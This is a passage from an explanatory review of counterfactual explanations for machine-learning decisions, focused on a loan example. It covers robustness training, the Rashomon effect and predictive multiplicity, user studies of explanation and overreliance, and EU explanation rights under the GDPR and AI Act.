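Here x′ is a finished counterfactual, x⁺ is a real case from the target class, and M is the model's score for that class. The term in square brackets is large when the model scores the counterfactual higher than the real case. Suppose the search finds that a lender's model gives a high approval score to someone with a debt of minus £12,000. Training then lowers the approval score for that input and raises it for a real borrower who repaid. The last term stops the scores from growing too large.

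The attack loss uses unfinished counterfactuals. Early in a search, every feature has moved by only a tiny amount, so the correct label should still be the original one. Altmeyer and colleagues store the most altered input within a set limit and train the model to give it the original label. This amounts to *adversarial training*, a standard defence that trains models on attacked inputs, but the attacks take almost no extra computation because the program has to run the search anyway.

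They tested the method on four artificial datasets, four datasets about people or housing, and images of handwritten digits. The attacks followed the model's gradient and could change each feature by up to 0.1. On the artificial data, the attacks had almost no effect on any model. On the other data, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks fell in some cases to nearly zero, while networks with counterfactual training remained far more accurate. Counterfactual training left accuracy on unaltered inputs about the same, except on one credit dataset, where accuracy was substantially lower.

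It is less clear how much of this robustness comes from the explanations. Robustness still improved when Altmeyer and colleagues removed the term in square brackets and kept the attack loss, which needs no finished explanation. It also improved when they removed the attack loss and kept the comparison with real cases. The second result is better evidence that realistic counterfactuals and robustness are linked. The full method was the most consistent. The main comparison was with ordinary training, not with the best available defences, and the default network had a single layer of 32 hidden units.

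The effects on the explanations were mixed. Counterfactuals were on average 16% closer to real cases of the target class. When the person could not change certain features, such as age, the distance to a valid counterfactual fell by 18% on average but rose by 18% on a dataset of credit-card customers and by 35% on the digits. With a fixed number of steps, the share of searches that reached the desired outcome also dropped, from 99% to 68% on census data and from 100% to 72% on the credit-card data.

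Altmeyer and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because longer searches would succeed more often and the lost counterfactuals include some that require only small changes but are unrealistic. That is a reasonable trade for a lender, but an applicant might disagree if one of those small changes would have got them the loan.

### Learning people's reasons

A more direct approach is to train a model on people's explanations of the right answers. Ross and colleagues compared models trained to give only an answer with models trained to give an answer and then a reason. They trained more than 700 models, because robustness varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

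The network produced its reason after its answer, so explaining could help only by changing what the network learned during training. The main tests used examples in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In the language inference data, "sleeping" usually appears in contradictions and "outdoors" in sentences that follow from the first sentence. A hard example might contain "sleeping" without being a contradiction. Ross and colleagues also tested on the crowd workers' edited pairs.

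For language inference, training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Learning to give reasons made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there were few examples. With many examples, it made nearly all the models less robust on some of the tests, though this mostly did not happen to the larger BART model. Results for a third family, T5, were mixed. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same family. On commonsense questions, the pattern was similar but weaker, and many of the differences were no bigger than the measurement error.

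Even when reasons helped, the gains were small. With 1,000 training examples, they raised the larger BART model's accuracy from 73.8% to 75.9% on the hard examples and from 71.2% to 73.0% on the edited pairs. To check whether the content mattered, Ross and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each was paired with a different example. Accuracy then fell below the level without reasons, to 71.3% and 69.1%. The benefit therefore came from the content of the reasons, not from the extra practice in writing.

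Some accurate reasons were also harmful. One commonsense question is where you would get a dog if you don't have one, with the options a pet store, outside, a neighbour's house, a park and a rug. The dataset has separate explanations of why the right answer is right and why each of the others is wrong. The table shows the larger BART model's accuracy after training on 1,000 questions with each kind of explanation.

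| Reasons in the training data | All test questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Why the right answer is right | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Both kinds combined | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Why the other answers are wrong | 44.2% | 45.3% |

The explanations of wrong answers were about twice as long as the others, but they still lowered accuracy when Ross and colleagues cut them to the same maximum length. Ross and colleagues suggest the cause may be that they are less relevant, since a sentence about why a rug isn't a pet shop has little to do with the right answer. Explanations of why a model rejected the alternatives aren't necessarily good training material, even though people often want them.

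### Reasoning before answering

If a model writes its reasons before its answer, the reasons can directly affect the answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to do this on 18 tasks. Each task had 20,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-3.5, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to the right answer.

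Training on reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, compared with training on answers alone. It also raised accuracy on two sets of science questions. But accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, and the benefit tended to be smaller on tasks that the model did well on without reasoning. The losses also appeared with other models, other prompts and reasoning written by stronger models.

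Longer outputs give a model more computation as well as more text to work from. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues replaced each piece of reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. On tasks where reasoning had lowered accuracy, the filler restored it to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the reasoning had caused the losses, not the extra computation or the unfamiliar format.

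Zhu and colleagues draw this conclusion only about the losses. In mathematics, the content probably matters too, because the model can use a written intermediate result in its next step, and filler contains no such result. Ross and colleagues' results with shuffled reasons also suggest that content matters, though their models gave the reasons after the answer.

The content of the reasoning did harm mostly by being illogical or missing the point. This happened in 75 of 100 sampled questions that the model got wrong with reasoning but the version trained on answers alone got right. For example, the model had to choose a topic for a news story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference. It reasoned that the story was about a company's decisions and chose "business", but the correct label was "science and technology". In another 23 questions, the reasoning just restated the question. The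 answer contradicted the reasoning in only 2.

Reasoning also improved *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Even when a well-calibrated model makes mistakes, its confidence gives users some warning of them. Zhu and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the five tasks that improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.51 after training on answers alone and 0.06 after training with reasoning.

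Zhu and colleagues did not attack their models, so these results do not show whether reasoning first makes a model harder to mislead. In principle, a model that reasons about a beer review could detect that an inserted sentence is about tea. But the inserted sentence could also influence the reasoning, and good reasoning protects an answer only if the model follows it, which the models in Wang's poker experiment often failed to do.

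The table sets out the conditions under which each route helped or failed.

| Route | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding text with a selector | Beer reviews, where the selector usually dropped the inserted opinion | Accuracy fell by 6 points instead of 34 |
| Hiding text with a selector | Hotel reviews, where it nearly always kept words such as "dirty" | Accuracy fell by 35 points instead of 20 |
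| Training the selector on human rationales | Inserted sentences that resemble the question | Larger falls, but about the same score after the attack |
| Edited pairs | Film reviews, 3,400 in total | BERT gained 4 to 5 points on reviews and posts from other sites |
| Edited pairs | Language inference, more than about 2,000 examples | Worse on new data than the same number of ordinary examples |
| The model's own counterfactuals | Small networks under gradient-based attacks | Much more accurate than ordinary networks, but some searches for counterfactuals failed more often |
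| People's reasons after the answer | Language inference, about 1,000 examples | Gains of about 2 points for the larger BART model |
| People's reasons after the answer | Language inference, up to 100,000 examples | Often less robust |
| Reasoning before the answer | Mathematics | Gains of more than 40 points in ordinary accuracy |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11 of 18 tasks | Lower ordinary accuracy, because of the content of the reasoning |

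## What statisticians mean by understanding a model

A counterfactual explanation can be valid, minimal and faithful to the lender's model, and still mislead an applicant who takes it as a fact about borrowers. "You would have got the loan with an income of £40,000" describes how one formula behaves. It doesn't show that people who earn £40,000 repay their loans, or that another formula fitted to the same records would give the same answer. Statisticians have long argued about how much anyone can learn about the world from a fitted model.

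### Two cultures

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into outcomes, such as survival. People in the *data modelling* culture assume a formula for what happens inside the box, fit it to data and draw conclusions from the fitted formula. People in the *algorithmic modelling* culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on cases held back from training. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he argued for the second.

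Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's. Standard tests were poor at detecting when the two differed. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a known amount of curvature, the tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Breiman therefore proposed trusting conclusions about the world drawn from a model only to the extent that the model predicts well.

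One example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Breiman compared logistic regression, a standard data model, with a random forest, a type of tree ensemble.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% |
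| Random forest, variable 12 | 14.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |

Variables 7 and 11 appeared most important in the full logistic regression, judging by its coefficients, but predictions from those two alone were less accurate than assuming that everyone survives. To find out which variables were important in the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, which were highly correlated, and using both predicted no better than using either alone.

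Bradley Efron, who had worked on the same data, replied that this was less decisive than it looked. When the patients were repeatedly resampled, variable 12 or 17 came up as important 60% of the time, and variable 19 came up 59% of the time. Efron asked in what sense any of them was "important", and Breiman conceded that the word had no satisfactory theoretical definition. Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the old ones. He added that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. It is enough for a post office reading handwritten addresses, but doctors studying hepatitis also want to understand the disease.

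David Cox disagreed more fundamentally. He accepted that a black box may be best for short-term forecasts in familiar conditions, such as flood warnings. But he argued that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, and that these predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about these cases but rejected the idea that statisticians should start every problem with a formal model. *The Two Cultures*, a retrospective written 20 years later, sides with Cox and Efron and criticizes Breiman for putting prediction before explanation.

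Breiman's standard requires a lender's model to predict well for borrowers whose data was not used to build it. Cox's standard also requires the lender to consider whether future borrowers will resemble past ones, which they may not if the lender moves into a new country or a recession begins.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argued that researchers in many fields fit models to test causal theories, then assume that a model which explains well must also predict well. Shmueli's later slides, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?* (2019), define explanatory modelling as testing theory-based causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as an empirical method for predicting new observations. The slides add a third use, descriptive modelling, which summarises a relationship without claiming a cause, and call it a misconception that one model is best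 for all three.

In the hepatitis data, logistic regression predicted better with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables. This may be because estimating 19 weights from 155 patients adds error to each weight, even if many of the other variables have real effects on survival. A researcher testing a theory about one of those variables would still need to include it.

"Explaining" here means using a model to explain the world, whereas a counterfactual explanation explains the model. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalled that he at first interpreted Breiman's division similarly, as one between models that describe data and causal models of the process that generates the data.

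### Many models, one set of data

Breiman had another reason not to infer nature's mechanism from a model. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and often many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. He found the same effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

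The Rashomon set of about equally good models has a formal definition:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is a class of models, such as all linear formulas, and L(f) is the loss of a model f, such as its share of wrong predictions. The best model in the class is f*, and ε is the tolerance. If f* makes wrong predictions for 20% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that makes wrong predictions for at most 21%.

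Suppose a second formula fits the lender's records exactly as well as the first:

s = 0.7·I − 0.2·D − 2.2

The applicant scores 2.1 − 0.3 − 2.2 = −0.4. Both formulas refuse the loan with the same score, but their counterfactuals differ.

| | Original formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Income needed, with the same debt | £40,000 | about £35,714 |
| Debt needed, with the same income | about £8,333 | paying off everything is not enough |
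| Extra income that offsets £10,000 more debt | £15,000 | about £2,857 |

With no debt, the applicant would still score −0.1 under the second formula. Each counterfactual is true of its own formula, and the lender's records give no reason to prefer either formula. An applicant can learn from the counterfactual which formula the lender happened to pick, but not whether clearing debts makes people creditworthy.

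The two formulas also disagree about other people. Someone who earns £50,000 and owes £25,000 scores −0.2 under the first and 0.8 under the second. Someone who earns £20,000 and owes nothing scores 0.1 under the first and −0.8 under the second. Equally accurate models can disagree if they make mistakes on different people.

### Measuring the disagreement

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of this disagreement. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one model in the Rashomon set. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer swapped the chosen model for one other model in the set.

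With two possible outcomes, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2L(f*) + ε. Marx and colleagues reach this limit in an artificial example with 100 cases, two yes/no features, and a positive label whenever exactly one feature is "yes". The best linear models each get 25 cases wrong, any two of them disagree on 50, and no case gets the same prediction from all of them.

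They then used exact solvers to measure how much models disagreed on real data. One dataset covered 5,380 people from the records of COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The best linear model was wrong about a third of the time. Among linear models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Two models with the same test error made opposite predictions for one person. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 points to the score in one model and 10.3 in the other. Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by race in data about violent crime, where it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

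In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar fairness between groups. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the decision boundary.

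The 91% describes a typical pair of models, while Marx and colleagues' 44% measures ambiguity, which describes the worst case, so the two aren't comparable. A closer comparison is the share of people about whom at least two of the 78 systems disagreed, which was about 30%. Even this may be too low, because 78 models are a small sample of the set. When Marx and colleagues replaced their exact search with 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions that differed only in their penalty settings, measured ambiguity on the COMPAS data fell from 44% to 10%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set can give a good estimate if developers vary the training data as well as the settings. The 30% may also be too low because Singh and Castillo required each system to lower a person's risk score as they made progress in prison, which ruled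 out many models that could have disagreed.

Models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. The 78 systems had very different weights, so two of them could both classify the same person as high-risk but imply different ways to lower the score, as the two loan formulas do. Marx and colleagues write that an ambiguity of 44% means a developer could produce conflicting explanations for 44% of predictions. The true share can be higher, because explanations can conflict even when the decisions match.

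Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, so that the people affected can challenge the choice of model. They suggest that a developer could then give the favourable outcome to anyone on whom the models disagree, or deploy no model. Singh and Castillo tested the first option by giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 systems. This wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for single scoring systems built without the fairness step, but it missed 31.1% of reoffenders instead of 17.0%. Accuracy averaged over the two groups hardly changed (70.6% against 70.0%), so the policy mainly replaced wrong labels with missed reoffenders, much as a more lenient threshold would. Singh and Castillo defend this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. A lender would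 have a weaker case for approving everyone whom any good model approved, since some of the extra borrowers would default and be worse off.

### Choosing a model people can read

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same effect. If many models fit about equally well, some are probably simple enough for a person to read, and a developer can use one of those instead of explaining a black box afterwards.

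Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the "Occam dilemma". He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F and A+. Rudin replies that random noise in the outcomes removes the conflict. Of two borrowers with identical records, one may repay and the other default, so no model can predict perfectly. This noise makes complicated models generalise poorly, so developers tend to choose simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones. If a large Rashomon set contains a wiggly curve relating age to repayment, it probably also contains a smoother curve close to that one.

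The argument doesn't apply when the input determines the label, as when a photograph either shows a chair or doesn't. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. Breiman's results partly fit this division. A forest had an error of 3.4% on handwritten or printed letters, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. On diabetes, where outcomes are much noisier, the forest's error was 24.2% and the tree's was 25.3%. The hepatitis data fit less well, since the forest clearly beat logistic regression. Rudin would answer that Breiman compared forests with models that were too simple or poorly optimised. Modern solvers can find much better small trees than Breiman's 1984 method could, and *generalised additive models*, which add up a separate curve for each feature, can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off.

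Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac, made much the same case in reply to Breiman in 2001. His scorecard, built from 27 customer characteristics, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called such results an exception and said that in credit rating, interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a money manager who picked shares with neural networks and showed clients simple trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs: "Keeps them happy!" A client could not have told from such a tree how closely it followed the network.

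The Catalan study supports Rudin and Hoadley. Its simple scoring systems had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost, a more complex tree-based method that an outside audit had recommended. One study doesn't show how often simple models come this close, but a developer can check for a particular problem by fitting both kinds of model. In Rudin's view, developers should do this before they use a black box for a high-stakes decision.

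A readable model also makes some explanations safer to act on. Fair, Isaac required scores to fall as certain signs of late payment increased. If a lender similarly requires that scores never fall as income rises, applicants can't lose approval by earning more than a counterfactual specifies. But readability doesn't remove the Rashomon effect. Both loan formulas fit on one line, yet a reader who understands them still can't tell which is closer to how borrowers behave.

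### Understanding a model by checking it

In Bayesian statistics, analysts use probabilities to describe their uncertainty about a model's parameters and update these probabilities using data. According to *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020), reading a model is not enough to understand it. The paper recommends fitting a series of models and comparing their conclusions, even when the analyst already has a model they like, because simpler and more complicated versions show what each part does. In one example, Gelman and colleagues start with a logistic regression for golf putts, replace it with a model built from first principles, test the new model on new data, and then account for how hard the player hits the ball.

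*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes another kind of comparison, the *posterior predictive check*, in which the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many datasets of the same size as the real one and looks for differences between the simulated and real data. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 500 self-employed borrowers an 8% chance of default. About 95% of the simulated datasets would have between 28 and 52 defaults in this group. If 75 of the real borrowers defaulted, the model is wrong in some way about self-employed people, and a counterfactual explanation for one of them would be based on the same error.

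*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) distinguishes such checks against real data from *verification*, which typically uses simulated data. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a post about the book that followed the 2020 paper, recommends simulating data from one model and fitting another. A lender could simulate borrowers who repay according to the original formula, fit a new formula to them, and repeat this many times. If the fitted formulas often resembled the second formula, the lender would know that its records are too few, or income and debt too closely related, to determine how much debt matters. It could then tell applicants that the £8,333 figure depends on an arbitrary choice.

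This approach takes more work than computing a test score, since someone has to specify how the data could have arisen and decide which discrepancies matter. Every model in the Rashomon set counts equally towards ambiguity, however odd it is, while a Bayesian analysis gives more weight to models that are more plausible given the data and prior knowledge. Marx and colleagues warn that a sample of models drawn this way can miss some competing models and so understate how much they conflict. A person whose loan depends on the choice of model may care about any good model that would have approved them, but an analyst estimating the effect of debt has reason to discount implausible models.

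### From the model to the world

Marx and colleagues take from Breiman the rule that people should rule out competing models before using one model's explanations to infer how the data arose. Breiman's own condition was that the model be accurate, because we can't learn much about the world from a model that barely beats guessing. But accuracy isn't enough. Hoadley argued that if a variable is important in one accurate model, an equally accurate model could leave it out and use other inputs that carry the same information. In the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 could replace each other in this way.

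One response is to look for what all the good models have in common. In both loan formulas, higher income helps an applicant and higher debt hurts, though the sizes of these effects differ. Rudin's group developed the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which finds many good models on many resampled versions of the data and reports the range of each variable's importance across them. A lender using it might find that income matters in every model, while debt matters a lot in some and very little in others.

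Even complete agreement among good models would not show that income causes repayment. Rudin points out that past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them, so every good model of reoffending could rely on a feature that has no effect on it. To estimate effects, Rudin prefers to match people who are almost identical except for one feature and compare their outcomes. For the loan applicant, this would mean comparing borrowers who earn £30,000 and £40,000 but are otherwise alike. The comparison can mislead if the two groups differ in ways the lender never recorded. It also needs repayment records for people like the applicant, which the lender won't have if it has always refused such people.

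## What people learn from these explanations and what the law requires

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a lender's model without teaching the applicant anything useful. Researchers test whether people find an explanation helpful, whether it helps them predict the system's other outputs, and whether it improves their decisions. They also measure *overreliance*, which means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others.

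### Ratings, predictions and decisions

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared two ways of wording the same explanation. Participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Another group read causal explanations, for example that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little. Other groups saw the same cases presented as decisions about whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle. Everyone then judged 16 new cases without explanations.

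In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated the counterfactuals more helpful than the causal explanations, but the two kinds led to equally accurate predictions. People were right 66% of the time about drivers and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Hong and Roth found a similar gap with language models' explanations, which raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

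In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's correct decisions more often after they read counterfactuals, but only by 3 or 4 percentage points. Judging by the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, counterfactuals made people about 15 points more accurate when it was safe to go ahead and about 8 points less accurate when it wasn't. People who had read counterfactuals were therefore more willing to go ahead in both situations, including driving while over the limit, which is a more dangerous mistake than not driving while under it. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help most when they mention the bad outcome, but a general increase in willingness to go ahead would produce the same pattern.

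In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app's decisions and explanations were all wrong. Neither kind of explanation had an advantage. People agreed with the wrong decisions about drivers 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for chemicals. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped people reject wrong decisions more than the kind of explanation did.

None of the experiments included a group without explanations, so they can't show how much either kind helped. The counterfactuals also used only "more" or "fewer" without giving an amount, which makes them less informative than the explanation in the loan example, which gave a figure of £40,000.

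### Learning from counterfactual feedback

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) compares players who receive counterfactual explanations with players who receive none. Players choose a mixture of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, and a model uses the mixture to determine whether the pack grows or shrinks. Every second round, all players see their recent choices, and some also see a mixture that would have produced a better result.

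In the first experiment, with 39 players, growth depended on three of the plants. After 12 rounds, no player without counterfactuals had raised their pack above the minimum of two aliens, while the packs of players with counterfactuals grew. Players with counterfactuals were also better at identifying which plants mattered, averaging 3.0 correct judgments out of five, compared with 1.9 for the other players. In the second experiment, with 43 players, only two plants mattered. Players with counterfactuals again had larger packs, but they were no better at identifying the important plants. Each counterfactual showed them a better mixture, so they could do well by copying it without understanding why it worked.

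Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used the game to test whether realistic counterfactuals help players more. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only mixtures that occurred in the training data. Among the 74 players analysed, those shown the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. The groups did not differ in how useful they found the explanations or how well they identified the important plants.

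Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite result. They suggest that the realistic mixtures differed more from what players had chosen, which may have made them harder to learn from. Players also did not know what aliens normally eat, so they could not tell which mixtures were realistic. The result may not apply to loan applicants, who know their own circumstances and have to carry out the advice in real life.

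### Contrasting the system's choice with a likely human one

Most methods for contrastive explanation take the foil from the user or choose the model's closest alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) instead predicted the answer a person would probably give and used that as the foil (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*).

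Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommended pilates for her and predicted that many people would choose resistance training. It scored both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, then subtracted one set of scores from the other, much as reward decomposition does for an agent's actions. A language model turned the differences into an explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation instead listed everything in favour of pilates.

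The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The table shows how often they followed the system when it was wrong and how often they were right on the final five, adjusted for their score on the first five.

| Help received | Followed wrong advice | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
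| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 59% | 43% |

Buçinca and colleagues found that people learned significantly more when an explanation contrasted the recommendation with the choice they were predicted to make than when they received an ordinary explanation. The difference was less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, so it may not last. The advantage over explanations that used a random alternative for the contrast was not statistically significant. People's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

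The contrast did not improve decisions made with the system's help. People who saw it were right 56% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw ordinary explanations and 31% for those without help. The system was right on 71% of the questions, so both groups that had its help would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

Contrastive explanations also did not reduce overreliance. When the system was wrong, people who had its help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help. This was a difficult test, because in these cases the explanation compared the system's wrong choice with an even worse one.

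### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that some systems should not make recommendations. Miller compares two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and defends that answer. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. On this account, contrastive explanations still resemble Bluster, because they give only the evidence that favours the recommendation. They can explain why the system rejected an option, but not why that option might be right.

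Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. A loan officer using it might see evidence that an applicant will repay and evidence that they will default, but no recommendation from the system. The idea draws on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow down the options, then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can make them fixate on one option too soon. Miller intends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to explore, which excludes most automated loan refusals.

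Tests of the proposal have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found in two experiments that it improved accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with giving people recommendations, although it made them slightly more likely to disregard good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the arguments for and against each option.

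Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people require before they say yes. They asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help based on GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. *Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell a real theme from a false one, d′, from the threshold for saying yes, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

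c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one person accepts 69% of real themes and 16% of false ones, while another accepts 84% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5 and are right 76.5% of the time if half the themes are real. But the first has a threshold of 0.25 and the second has a threshold of −0.25, so the second makes more false accusations and misses fewer real cases.

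Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people who had no help, people who saw only recommendations had a threshold 0.19 lower, and those who also saw explanations had one 0.34 lower. The threshold did not change significantly for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only recommendations. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different.

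Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but some lowering could be an improvement, because the estimated threshold without help was 1.16, which is very strict when 0 is neutral. That depends on which kind of mistake is worse. A police force may want to avoid false accusations, while a doctor screening for a serious disease may care more about missed cases.

### What readers wrongly infer

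Even people who understand a counterfactual may read too much into it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a bank that advises a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might assume that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is 34, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complex model, any of these assumptions may be false. Even in the simple loan example, only the first is true. The £40,000 advice fails if the applicant's debt grows, and it fails for a similar applicant who owes more.

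The proposed remedy is an *explanation card*, on which the lender states when and to whom the advice applies. In one example, based on German credit data, the model's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The card lists conditions that few applicants would guess from this advice alone. Larger savings would also work, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job could alter the decision. The same advice applies to similar applicants younger than 26.5.

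The paper argues that people are likely to make these assumptions but leaves later studies to measure how often they do and whether cards help. There is some evidence of a related mistake, treating a statement about a model as a fact about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), a corrective note lowered people's estimates of what an action would achieve to about the level of those who had seen only the system's prediction.

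### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Academics argued for years about whether this right includes an explanation of the individual decision. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that it does.

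A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on the case, quotes the Court as requiring a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that lets the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The explanation must also allow the person to challenge the decision.

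The Court's press release adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed with the same law in mind. But the Court doesn't require this information, and a single counterfactual probably wouldn't satisfy the rest of the ruling. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with an income of £40,000" doesn't learn that the lender also used their debt.

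A company that withholds an explanation by calling its model a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A lender also can't always avoid these duties by buying a score from another firm. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives the score a determining role.

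Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has gone further for loans. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a person makes the final decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use. The organisation that uses the system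 must give the explanation, unless other EU law already provides the right.

A 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems (Articles 8 to 15) until 2 December 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, gives the same date for the checks organisations must make before using such systems. Article 86 is a separate provision, so we can't tell from these dates when a refused applicant can first rely on it.

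### What US lenders must tell applicants

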